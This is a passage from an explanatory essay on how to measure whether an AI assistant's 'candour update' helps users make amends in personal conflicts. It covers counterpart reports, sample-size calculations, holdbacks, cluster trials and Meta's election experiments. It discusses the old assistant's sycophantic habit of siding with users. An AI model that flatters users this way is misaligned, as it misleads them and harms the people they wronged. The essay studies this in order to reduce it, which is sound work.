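The receipts record what students bought, but not whether they became better people. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because the philosophers who write about it largely agree that it is better to eat less factory-farmed meat. Most students did not agree that eating such meat is unethical, though agreement was higher in the groups that had studied meat (43%) than in the groups that had studied charity (29%).

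Readers who think that factory farming inflicts terrible suffering for the sake of taste will regard the fall in meat purchases as a moral improvement. Others will regard it as a change of diet, or as a sign that teachers had too much influence. The records did not distinguish factory-farmed meat from other meat, and students may have replaced some of the meat with snacks or milky coffee. Better receipts could resolve these uncertainties, but not the disagreement about whether the change was a moral improvement.

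The argument about charity was not as successful. Compared with students who had read about meat, students who had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries were less likely to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the challenge, or the article may have broadened their idea of what counts as a luxury. Researchers should allow for the possibility that a moral argument has the opposite of its intended effect, just as the brother might become more stubborn when the assistant questions him.

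The draft preregistration for the candour update avoids most disagreements about values by resting its main claim on clear wrongs.

### Better words and no better result

One person can apologize, but repair also depends on how the other person responds. A study of petitions shows that better writing doesn't guarantee a better response. In 2023, the petition site Change.org introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia.

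With access to the tool, the median petition became about 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions used a more varied vocabulary but became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from the period with access better written and more persuasive than earlier ones. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have made no difference, but a large improvement is unlikely. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

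Before the tool was introduced, well-written petitions tended to attract more support. Afterwards, writing quality predicted support less well, and on some measures better-rated petitions did worse. A researcher who had confirmed the old relationship and then used writing quality to evaluate the tool would have called it a success. Researchers need to check writing quality, like an approval rate, against the outcome again after the change.

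Corpus and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the disappointing results, none of which they could test. The tool may have improved the wording but not the substance. Readers may have suspected that an AI wrote the text. Or writers may have felt less ownership of the petitions and done less to promote them. All three could apply to apologies. If the assistant writes an eloquent message for the brother to send, his sister may find nothing in it about what he did, or wonder whether he wrote it. He may also feel that sending it was enough.

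### Asking the other person

The sister knows better than anyone whether her brother has put things right with her. A month after the conversation, researchers could ask her whether he had acknowledged telling their parents, whether he had done anything about it, and whether anything still needed to be done. Without reports from the person who was wronged, a study of repair has to rely almost entirely on people who have a reason to think well of themselves.

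Her account can also be wrong. She may be too angry to count a sincere apology, or may not notice that he has stopped passing on what she tells him. It therefore helps to ask both of them and keep the cases where they disagree in the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that under the new version the share of users at fault who say they made amends rises by eight points, but the share whose counterpart agrees rises by only one. Most of the apparent improvement would then be in what users believe or claim. If both shares rose by about the same amount, exaggeration would be a much less likely explanation.

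A larger problem is who answers. If users pass on the invitation themselves, they will probably do so more often when things have gone well. Suppose that 36% of users at fault make amends under either version. With the old version, researchers hear from the counterpart in half of the cases where the user made amends and a quarter of the others. The repair rate among the counterparts who answer is then

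(0.36 × 0.5) / (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that users of the new version are prouder of having apologised, so that researchers hear from 60% of the counterparts with whom they made amends. The figure becomes

(0.36 × 0.6) / (0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.25) ≈ 57%.

Repair appears to have risen by more than four points, but it hasn't changed at all.

Researchers can recruit people in pairs before there is a conflict to study. Siblings, couples, housemates or colleagues would agree that either of them may receive short questionnaires about their disagreements. The researchers would contact both members of a pair directly, whatever happened between them. People who sign up together probably get on better than average, so the results may not apply to people who have stopped speaking. Participants may also behave better because they know that researchers will ask about their disagreements.

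For conflicts outside these pairs, the researchers need the user's permission, because the sister would learn from an invitation that her brother had discussed her with someone. They can truthfully describe the project as a study of how people deal with disagreements, but they should not tell her which version he used. If the user describes violence, threats or fear, they should not contact the counterpart. The study will therefore lack counterpart reports for some of the conflicts where bad advice could do the most damage, and nobody should take a good overall result as reassurance about those conflicts.

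### Effects that appear only where there is a reason

Even if both people agree that there was an apology, the wrong person may have apologised. An assistant could increase apologies by making users more considerate or by making them more submissive. More submissive users will also apologise more often when someone else is at fault, which more considerate users have no reason to do.

Greater consideration would therefore show up as a selective effect, and a simple measure of selectivity is

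the change in repair among users at fault − the change in apologies among wronged users.

Selectivity is six points if the update raises repair by six points and leaves unwarranted apologies unchanged, but zero if it raises both by six, because users have then only become more apologetic. Researchers should report both changes and the difference between them, because selectivity would also be six points if repair stayed the same and unwarranted apologies fell by six. That fall might be welcome, but it wouldn't mean that more users had made amends.

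Mistakes in classifying the conflicts make an effect look less selective. Suppose the readers are wrong about one in five of the users they class as at fault and one in five of those they class as wronged. If the true change is six points among users at fault and zero among users who were wronged, the measured changes will be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. Selectivity falls from 6 to 3.6, and the update appears to have caused some unwarranted apologies when it caused none. This is another reason to rest the main claim on clear cases and to collect the counterpart's account before classifying the conflicts.

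Selectivity can also be more detailed. Users should be more willing to make amends for a serious betrayal than for a forgotten birthday. The brother should apologise for breaking a confidence but not for worrying about his sister's debts. If both siblings consult the assistant about this quarrel, both would apologise if they had become more submissive, but mostly only the brother would if they had become more considerate.

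A selective effect does not prove that users are exercising judgement, because an accurate assistant with obedient users would also produce one. Suppose the new version tells 90% of users at fault that they are at fault, but also says this to 10% of wronged users. If everyone who hears it becomes ten points more likely to apologise, apologies rise by nine points among users at fault and one point among wronged users. Selectivity is then eight points, even though the users have only deferred to the assistant. This may happen in practice, since participants in the AI Security Institute's trial reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

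The assistant's mistakes can help show whether users obey it or judge its advice for themselves. Participants describe their conflict before the assistant replies, so researchers can later give the accounts from both groups to the new version and find the users it blames even though they were the ones wronged. They can then compare those who talked to the new version during the study with those who talked to the old one. If those who talked to the new version apologise much more often, users are accepting a verdict they had good reason to reject. If the two groups hardly differ, but users whom the new version rightly blames make amends more often after talking to it than after talking to the old one, users are probably weighing what it tells them. Such mistakes should be rare, so the estimate will be rough, and the new version may respond differently in a real conversation than it does to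 a written account.

Researchers can also test how people behave when they aren't using the assistant. Someone who understood why it was wrong to break a confidence should be more careful with the next one, even if he never discusses it with an AI. Researchers could ask participants in both groups to stop using AI for personal advice during the same two weeks, then ask them and the other people involved about any conflict that arose. This is better than comparing the conflicts that users choose to handle alone, because the update may change which ones those are. For example, a user who expects criticism may bring the assistant only the quarrels he thinks he will win. Most people won't have a serious quarrel in two weeks, so the test needs many participants. Some of them will use an assistant despite the request.

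### Who wrote the apology

The company can see whether its assistant drafted an apology, but usually not whether the user sent it. It relies on the users who come back to report what happened. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users said they had sent messages drafted or coached by the AI to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "it wasn't me".

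Suppose that under the old version, 36 of every 100 users at fault make amends, 6 of them only by sending a message the assistant wrote. Under the new version, 42 make amends, 14 of them only by sending such a message. The total rises by 6, but the number who do something of their own falls from 30 to 28. That fall would be easy to miss in a count of apologies.

Researchers could detect this by asking users how they apologised and, if both people consent, comparing the message with drafts in the user's conversations. Software meant to recognise AI writing is not a good substitute. It may be biased, which is why Corpus and colleagues avoided classifying individual petitions for their main analysis, and it cannot determine whether someone meant what an AI helped them write.

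Someone who writes badly may sincerely mean an apology written with the assistant, so researchers should check whether anything else happened, such as a conversation, a repayment or a change in how the user treats the person they wronged. They should express the result as a share of all users at fault. If they looked only at people who wrote their own apologies, they would be comparing different kinds of people under the two versions of the assistant.

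### A measurement plan for the candour update

The following plan fills the gap in the draft preregistration. As before, the two versions of the assistant should differ only in candour, so both must be equally willing to draft messages.

1. **Before the first reply.** We collect accounts of the conflict for the independent readers to classify, as in the draft.
2. **After the conversation.** The user rates how far he was in the right and says what he intends to do. We use these answers to understand any effect, not to decide whether the update succeeded.
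3. **After a month.** We ask the user and the counterpart the same specific questions about what has happened between them, without mentioning the assistant.
4. **Repair.** For users at fault, repair means that the user acknowledged the particular wrong to the counterpart and did something to put it right, and that the counterpart confirms both. She does not have to forgive him.
5. **Unwarranted apologies.** We count one if either person reports it. A counterpart who was in the wrong may prefer not to mention it.
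6. **Missing counterparts.** The main analysis uses pairs recruited in advance. For other users, we correct self-reported repair using the rate of unconfirmed claims among the pairs, separately for each version. We also show how the result changes if that rate is higher among people whose counterpart did not answer.
7. **Records.** We ask a random subset of pairs for permission to check calls or payments that they have reported.
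8. **Authorship.** We report the share of users at fault whose only act of repair was to send a message that an AI wrote.
9. **Obedience.** We compare apologies between the two groups among wronged users whom the new version blames, and ask both groups to spend two weeks without AI advice on personal matters.
10. **Harm.** We measure the well-being of both people and report any deterioration by version.

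The researchers also have to decide in advance what to do if the measures disagree. If users report more repair but counterparts do not, the claim fails, however much users' reports rise. If counterparts confirm more repair but AI-written messages account for all of the increase, the researchers may say that more people received an apology, but not that the update made users better at recognising or correcting their own wrongs.

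## Comparing users who get the change with users who do not

Suppose the measurement plan works, and 42% of users at fault have made amends within a month of consulting the new version. The company still has to estimate how many would have done so with the old one. Last year's figure could mislead because users and their quarrels change from year to year. Comparing users who switched early with users who waited could also mislead, because people who volunteer for a more candid assistant may already be more willing to apologise.

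### Random assignment and the holdback

Random assignment, which companies already use in A/B tests, avoids both problems. Before anyone sees the new version, a program randomly decides which accounts will get it. The brother's age, his conscience and how he gets along with his sister don't affect the assignment, so with enough accounts the two groups will be alike on average in these respects and in ones nobody thought to measure. The groups are also compared over the same weeks. If the researchers treat them alike in every other way, any difference in repair beyond chance comes from the version.

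Most experiments of this kind are short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draw on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. A company that releases updates within days may not want to wait even a month to learn about repair. It can instead use a holdback, releasing the update to everyone except a randomly chosen group, say 1% of users, who keep the old version.

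Facebook ran a holdback on something close to a value change. It gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that account for quality, such as those aimed at clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others after one month and less active after two years. These results concern activity and don't show whether anyone behaved better.

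Sigerson and colleagues list long experiments, none of which involved an AI assistant, and mention chatbots only to say that similar problems may arise there. A general search for holdback research also turned up no published example involving an assistant, though companies may well run holdbacks privately.

*SQR* (2018), which sets out principles for releasing features in stages, says that most long-term holdbacks end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only when they have a clear objective, usually because people's response to a feature may change over time. The candour update qualifies, since users may resent the questions at first and value them later, or may learn to tell their stories in ways that escape criticism. The company also needs a reason for leaving some people with a version it believes is worse, and its best reason is that it does not yet know whether the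 new version is better.

### Which version to compare it with

The result can depend on what the comparison group receives. In the AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants who had followed the chatbot's advice whether it had made them feel better. Those who had discussed a personal problem gave about the same answers as those who had discussed a hobby, so by this measure the personal advice had no detectable added benefit. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

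The company could compare the new version with any of the following.

| Comparison group uses | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | Do people do better with the update than with what it replaced? | Which part of the update was responsible |
| An equally pleasant version without the value change | Did the candour itself make a difference? | Whether the whole release was worth keeping |
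| A rival assistant | Would people do better elsewhere? | Which of many differences matters |
| No AI | Is this assistant better than friends or one's own judgement? | Whether the update improved it |

The old version is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the release. But suppose the new version is also warmer and asks more thoughtful questions, and that 36% of users at fault make amends after talking to the old version and 42% after talking to the new one. Some of that difference may arise because a pleasant conversation put users in a generous mood, regardless of what the assistant said about who was at fault.

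The equally pleasant version separates the effect of this charm from the moral influence. It keeps the old version's habit of siding with the user, but matches the new one in warmth, length and number of questions. For example, it might ask the brother how long the quarrel has troubled him, where the new version would ask whether his sister had spoken in confidence. If 40% of users at fault make amends with this version, the candour added two percentage points and the better manner added four. If 42% do, the candour added nothing and the better manner produced the whole gain. An equally charming assistant with bad values might do just as well on this measure.

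Making two versions equally pleasant is hard, because people who are told they are at fault will usually like the answer less, however kindly the assistant puts it. If the company made the comparison version duller until the ratings matched, the two would again differ in manner. It would do better to match ratings on conversations that involve no fault, such as planning a holiday, and then ask independent readers to compare the tone of the two versions in conflicts. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral wording suggests a developer can vary manner and verdict separately.

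This comparison still measures the effect of candour as a whole. To separate the effect of ending flattery from the effect of starting criticism, the company would need to add a version that takes no side, like the neutral AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and another group of participants to use it.

Comparisons with a rival AI and with using no AI matter for other decisions. If 45% of similar people make amends without consulting any AI, an update that raises the share among users from 36% to 42% leaves the product harmful, though less so than before. Researchers could test this by asking a random group to stop using AI for personal advice, though not everyone would comply, and some would ask friends who are just as quick to take their side. A comparison with a rival is harder to interpret because the rival differs in many ways and its developer can change it at any time.

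### How many people it takes

To detect a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, each arm of the experiment (each of the groups being compared) needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people whose outcome is known. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real and as large as supposed, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it.

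Suppose repair, as counterparts report it, rises from 30% to 31%. The first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2139 = 0.4239, and the divisor is 0.01² = 0.0001, so each arm needs about 33,300 people. A one-point rise would fall short of the 2-point limit in the draft preregistration, but the company may still want to know about it, because it would mean 10,000 more people making amends for every million users at fault.

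Because the formula squares the difference, larger effects need far fewer people. Detecting a rise from 36% to 42% takes only about 1,000 people per arm. Showing that the rise exceeds the 2-point limit takes about 2,300, since only the four points above the limit then count. Ruling out harm takes more. If unwarranted apologies stay at 20%, the study needs about 6,300 wronged users per arm to show that they have risen by less than 2 points. If each of the two tests has an 80% chance of succeeding, both will succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so a careful company would recruit more people than this.

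Even a holdback of millions of people can be too small. With 500 million users, a 1% holdback contains 5 million people. Suppose one in 50 of them discusses a conflict with the assistant during the study, half of these are clearly at fault, and researchers get answers from both sides in one in ten of those cases. That leaves 5,000 people. With a comparison group of the same size, the study could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 32.6%, but not a rise from 30% to 31%.

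Averaging over all users would make the effect much harder to detect. Suppose the researchers asked all users about their most recent conflict, whether or not they had taken it to the assistant. If only one user in 50 had done so, a one-point effect among those users would change the overall average by a fiftieth of a point. The random variation between people would be as large as before, so the study would need about 50² = 2,500 times as many people, or roughly 83 million per arm.

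Researchers can fix this by analysing only the people whom the change could have affected, which *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) calls triggered analysis. Here, the trigger is describing a conflict to the assistant. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives a method for also finding the effect on all users, which estimates the effect among triggered users and then scales it down to the whole user base. If one user in 50 describes a conflict, a one-point rise among those users is a rise of 0.02 points overall, and researchers can detect it by following up 33,300 of them per arm instead of 83 million people.

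The reduction in sample size is smaller when the outcome can occur only after the trigger. If researchers count only amends that follow a conversation with the assistant, users without such a conversation all score zero and add no variation. The rates across all users are then 0.6% and 0.62%, and comparing them takes about 2.4 million people per arm.

### When narrowing the comparison misleads

Triggered analysis is safe only if the update has no influence on who is in it. Suppose that in each arm 10,000 users at fault would normally discuss their conflicts. Half are reflective people, 50% of whom make amends, and half are defensive people, 10% of whom do, so the overall rate is 30%. Now suppose the update changes nobody's conduct but leads 1,000 of the defensive users to stop mentioning their quarrels. Repair among the remaining users is

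(5,000 × 50% + 4,000 × 10%) / 9,000 ≈ 32.2%.

The update appears to have raised repair by more than two points, but only because it drove away some of the people least likely to apologise.

Researchers can reduce this risk by including users from their first message about a conflict, before the assistant replies, and keeping them in the analysis whatever they do next. Even then, users may have learned from an earlier exchange about something else that the new version is critical. It would be safer to keep everyone on the old version and randomly assign each user to a version when they first describe a conflict. The update can't have affected their decision to bring up the conflict, because they made it before any contact with the new version.

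Counting the users who discuss a conflict in each arm can reveal some problems with comparing them. If each arm has a million users, and 20,000 discuss a conflict with the old version but only 19,000 with the new one, something is wrong with the comparison, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 400. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) relies on such checks before comparing triggered users, meaning those the change could have affected. Equal counts are reassuring but don't prove that the groups are alike, because the update might lead 1,000 defensive users to stop discussing conflicts and 1,000 reflective ones to start.

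An unbiased result may still describe an unrepresentative group of users. In an example from *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, one kind of user is half as common as another, and 10% of the first kind trigger the analysis, compared with 50% of the second. Among triggered users, the second kind therefore outnumbers the first 10 to 1. If the first kind were older users and the second kind younger, the study would mostly measure how candour affects younger users. Researchers can give the older users' results more weight, but this does not show the effect on older people who would never ask an assistant about a quarrel.

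They could also analyze only the conversations in which the two versions would give different answers. In many quarrels both would give the same answer, and including these dilutes the effect. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) finds that this improves precision, but that identifying all the differences takes a lot of computation. Checking a sample takes less, and the bias this introduces shrinks as the sample grows. For an assistant, the check works best on the first reply, because the user's later messages depend on which version has answered him. It could therefore miss a difference that appears only when the brother argues back.

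### What can go wrong after assignment

Some users will dislike the updated AI's candour and stop using it. Researchers should keep them in the study, in their randomly assigned group, because their leaving is one of the update's effects. If a user in a family quarrel deletes the app and turns to a more flattering AI, the researchers still want to know whether he apologised, and they can ask him if he consents.

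Missing answers are a bigger problem. Suppose that 90% of the new group and 95% of the old group answer the follow-up, and that the repair rates among those who answer are 42% and 36%. If nobody missing from the new group made amends and everybody missing from the old group did, the true rates would be 37.8% and 39.2%, and the update would have reduced repair. This worst case is unlikely, but the company should report it. A difference in response rates between the groups is a warning sign. Luettgau and colleagues found no evidence of such a difference, but they recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and ordinary users of an assistant would probably be harder to reach.

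Many people also use more than one assistant. If 30% of users in both groups get their advice about the quarrel from a rival assistant, an effect of six points will show up as 4.2. This is still a fair estimate of the update's effect when rivals are available, but it understates the effect of a candid conversation. Researchers should ask at follow-up which assistants people consulted, but they should not exclude those who used a rival, because the update may have caused them to switch.

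Participants may work out which version they have, and this can change how they behave. Someone who reads that the company has released a more honest assistant, and recognises it in his own conversations, may try to be more honest himself. People in the holdback may read the same news and ask the old version to be blunt with them, which makes the groups more alike. Researchers can describe both versions in the same words when they invite people, then ask participants at the end which version they think they had and why. They shouldn't drop those who guess correctly, because people whom the new version told they were at fault will be among the likeliest to guess. Reports from counterparts, such as a participant's sister, are partly protected because she doesn't know which version her brother used, although his knowing may still affect how he treats her.

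Spillovers are another source of error, as when the brother's new habits influence a friend who is in the holdback.

Later updates cause the most trouble in a long study. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems of their field, because in many long experiments one group keeps receiving new features while the other does not. After six months, the holdback group would lack both the candour and every later improvement in accuracy, memory and speed. The company could freeze both versions, but participants would then be stuck with an ageing product and might leave. It could instead build each later release twice, with and without the candour. Candour would then remain the only difference between the groups, but every release would need extra training and testing.

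At a minimum, researchers need a dated log of all changes, and they should run the same test conversations on both versions every week. A change that reaches both groups equally leaves the comparison fair, but it can alter what the comparison means, as happened in a large experiment on Facebook.

### Meta's election experiments

In 2020, researchers at Meta and outside academics studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either the usual algorithm-ordered feed or a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

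*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) reports that the chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 21%. Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that users with the new feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources. But they were not significantly more or less polarised than the control group, and no more or less likely to say they had voted.

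A result described as "not significantly" different should be reported with the size of the effect. Cunningham (2023) puts the effects on affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party, at less than 0.03 standard deviations in this experiment and two related ones, with intervals of about ±0.03. Eckles, a former Facebook employee who wrote down predictions before seeing the results, expected effects of 0.02 or smaller and thought the experiments would be severely underpowered. Tens of thousands of participants were therefore too few to determine whether effects of the expected size existed.

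Such small effects could still matter. Cunningham points out that the experiments changed each participant's feed for about a month and a half before the average survey, while their friends and family kept theirs. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media as a whole might have an effect 10 or 20 times larger, though Cunningham doubts for other reasons that it is the main cause of American polarisation.

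The dispute over the experiment concerns its control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to the usual feed around the election, some of them during the experiment, to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and readers could easily take this to describe Facebook's algorithm at any time.

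Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% from 3 November, election day. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the reported difference. They acknowledge that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, that the periods don't match exactly, and that a surge of misinformation around the election might have affected their estimate.

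A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the comparison. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. The emergency period covers a little over half of the experiment. If the changes caused the whole 24% fall, did not affect the chronological feed, and people saw about the same amount of content each week, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 68 without them. The difference between the feeds would then have been 32% instead of 41%, which is smaller but still substantial.

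Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used" for comparison. This is a fair answer to the charge that they claimed too much for the usual algorithm, but a weaker one to Bagchi and colleagues' main complaint, that the ranking system had changed during the study and readers had no way of knowing. The random assignment still supports a comparison between the chronological feed and Facebook's feed as it was that autumn, but the results are weaker evidence about ordinary times. The finding on polarisation was probably less affected, since the average survey took place only days after the election, when the emergency changes had had little time to influence anyone's attitudes.

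Guess and colleagues had preregistered their experiment, but as Bagchi and colleagues note, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and a company that knows it is being studied could adjust them to look better. An AI company could make its new version look better by letting the old one deteriorate during the trial. Outsiders cannot easily run such a trial themselves, because real-world tests of a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation. That cooperation is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Michael Wagner, whom the Meta project appointed to evaluate it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (Iyer quotes both judgements).

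Relying on volunteers is another limitation. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation took part, and according to Iyer, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States. People who agree to a study of their quarrels may be just as unusual. The company can at least compare them with other users on data it already has, such as how often they use the assistant and how often they ask about conflicts. It should also give an outside group the dated log of changes and let that group run the weekly test conversations, so that nobody has to discover an unreported update years later from another dataset.

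## Effects that spread and rollouts that reach everyone

People in a holdback keep the old version, but they live among people who have the new one. A holdback therefore measures what one person gains from the new version when nearly everybody else already has it. A whole society may gain more or less than this.

Suppose the brother has the candour update and his sister is in the holdback. He apologises for telling their parents about her debts, and she replies that she should have told them herself. The researchers record her admission as an outcome under the old version. This is a spillover, an effect of the change on someone who did not receive it. It makes the two groups look more alike than they would if each version affected only its own users.

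Spillovers can also reach people who don't know any users. If apologising becomes more ordinary, people who have never opened the app may do it more readily. If people widely suspect that a machine prompts apologies, they may stop accepting them and then stop offering them. Either shift would affect the holdback group as much as everyone else, so it would not show up in the difference between the two groups' repair rates.

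The population effect is the difference between what would happen if everyone had the new version and what would happen if no one had it. Let R(own, others) be the repair rate among people at fault, given the version they have and the version that the people around them have. Then

population effect = R(new, new) − R(old, old)

holdback comparison ≈ R(new, new) − R(old, new).

The invented figures below show how far apart these can be.

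| | Repair if no one has the new version | Repair in the holdback | Repair among users of the new version | Holdback comparison | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologising becomes normal | 30% | 35% | 37% | +2 | +7 |
| Apologies lose their worth | 30% | 22% | 28% | +6 | −2 |

In the first row, the holdback misses most of the benefit. In the second, a company relying on the holdback would keep an update that made things worse.

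A small trial before the release estimates R(new, old) − R(old, old), which also leaves out the change in norms, because almost nobody around the participants has the new version yet. The company could compare the trial's old-version users with the later holdback, since both groups have the old version and only their surroundings differ. In the first row, this would reveal the five-point spillover. But the two groups are measured at different times, so the comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed in between.

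### Assigning whole communities

To measure a population effect, researchers need to compare populations that have the new version with populations that don't. Cluster randomisation creates these populations by assigning whole groups, such as towns or schools, to one version or the other. Most quarrels and many norms then stay within a group where everyone has the same version.

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) used this design to test whether a radio programme could change how people treat each other. Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), a soap opera about conflict between two fictional communities. Some characters befriend or fall in love with people from the other community and speak out against leaders who want violence.

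Paluck chose 12 communities: eight from the general population, two of genocide survivors and two of Twa, a small minority. She paired each with the most similar community of its kind, then randomly picked one of each pair to hear New Dawn while the other heard a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants played them four 20-minute episodes in a group, which is how Rwandans often listen to the radio. Both sets of communities gathered and shared drinks in the same way, so they differed only in what they heard.

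New Dawn was on national radio throughout the year, so Paluck had to persuade the control communities not to listen. They agreed to wait in return for a portable stereo and the whole year's episodes on cassette. Some people may have listened anyway, which would make the measured effect too small.

The programme did little to change people's beliefs. Its listeners were no more likely than the control groups to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what the programme taught.

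New Dawn did change listeners' sense of what people do and ought to do. By Paluck's estimate, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had only about a 40% chance after a year of listening. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

To observe behaviour, the researchers gave each community the stereo at a farewell party and recorded how people decided to share it. In the control communities, someone typically proposed giving it to the local authority and the others agreed. In the New Dawn communities, people more often objected, for instance by arguing that the group should look after it together. Paluck's counts add up to seven dissenting opinions in the New Dawn communities and one in the control communities, with the same totals for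 comments about cooperating.

These numbers are small. On both counts, the New Dawn community was ahead in four of the six pairs and level in the other two. If the programme had made no difference, the New Dawn community would still be ahead in all four untied pairs about one time in 16. Paluck reports both differences as statistically significant, but they seem suggestive at best. The interviews are stronger evidence because they covered all 480 people, though they too come from only 12 communities.

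If the candour update works in a similar way, a study that measured only beliefs would miss the effect, and one that assigned people individually might miss it too. Paluck argues that the programme's effect cannot be separated from the effect of listening in a group, where people hear an idea and also see others accept it. Most people consult an assistant alone, so candour may change norms more slowly, or only once users start to talk about it.

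Participants in Rwanda discussed New Dawn with neighbours outside the experiment, which is one way for a norm to spread. But Paluck measured the programme's effects only on the people who had gathered to listen, so the trial can't show how the rest of the community changed.

### How many communities it takes

People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 people from one town provide less information than 10,000 from all over a country. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. If each cluster has *m* participants, it is worth

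*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent people. With 10,000 participants per town and an invented ρ of 0.01, each town is worth 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 99 people. Detecting a rise in repair from 30% to 31% takes about 33,300 independent people per arm, so it takes 33,300 / 99 ≈ 336 towns per arm, or about 670 in total.

That is more than three times the number of countries in the world. If the company assigned 100 countries to each version, it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.8 points or more. Countries probably also differ from each other more than towns do, which would further weaken the experiment.

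Even a correlation of 0.01 makes towns differ enough that a one-point effect is hard to see. If the average repair rate is 30%, a typical town's rate is about 4.6 points away from the average (√(0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.046). Following more people in each town barely helps, because however large *m* becomes, a town never provides more information than 1/ρ = 100 independent people would.

But following fewer people in each town loses little information. With 500 participants, a town still provides as much information as about 83 independently sampled people, so about 800 towns would be enough, for a total of 400,000 people instead of 6.7 million. Knowing how the towns differed beforehand also reduces the number needed. If earlier repair rates predicted 80% of the variation between towns with 10,000 participants each, the number of towns would fall from 670 to about 140. Paluck's matched pairs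 serve the same purpose. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run an experiment of this size within one or two large countries, provided it measured repair there first.

Effects can spread between towns, because the brother and sister may live in different ones and people everywhere read the same news. This spread usually makes the measured effect too small, just as stray radio listening would have done in Rwanda. To limit this, researchers can choose clusters that contain most of the relationships they are studying, such as schools if they are studying quarrels between teenagers.

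Researchers can also measure the spillover separately by varying the share of users who get the update, for example none in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. If users who keep the old version make amends more often in towns where half the users have the update than in towns where nobody does, the difference is an effect of their neighbours using the new version.

### Releasing the update in stages

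A company that wants everyone to have the update can still create a comparison by releasing it in different places at different times. Facebook, for example, started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006. Students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

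Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. For example, suppose repair rises from 30% to 35% in towns that get the candour update in spring, and over the same months from 33% to 36% in towns that get it in autumn. The estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. This removes the influence of lasting differences between the towns and of anything that affects them all equally. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets of towns would have changed by the same amount without the update.

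More selective colleges tended to get access to Facebook earlier. If students' mental health was already worsening faster at those colleges, that decline would look like an effect of Facebook in a simple comparison. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed colleges that joined at different times to have different steady trends. They also compared students at the same college, in the same round of the survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison does not require mental health to follow parallel trends across colleges.

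In a staggered rollout, a college that already has Facebook may serve as the comparison for one that is just getting it, even though Facebook is still changing the first college. This can distort the estimate if effects grow with time, as they did here. Braghieri and colleagues checked their results with several newer methods that address the problem, and the main finding held.

They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to an increase of about two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The finding relies on students' self-reports and applies to the Facebook of that time, which had fewer features than today's.

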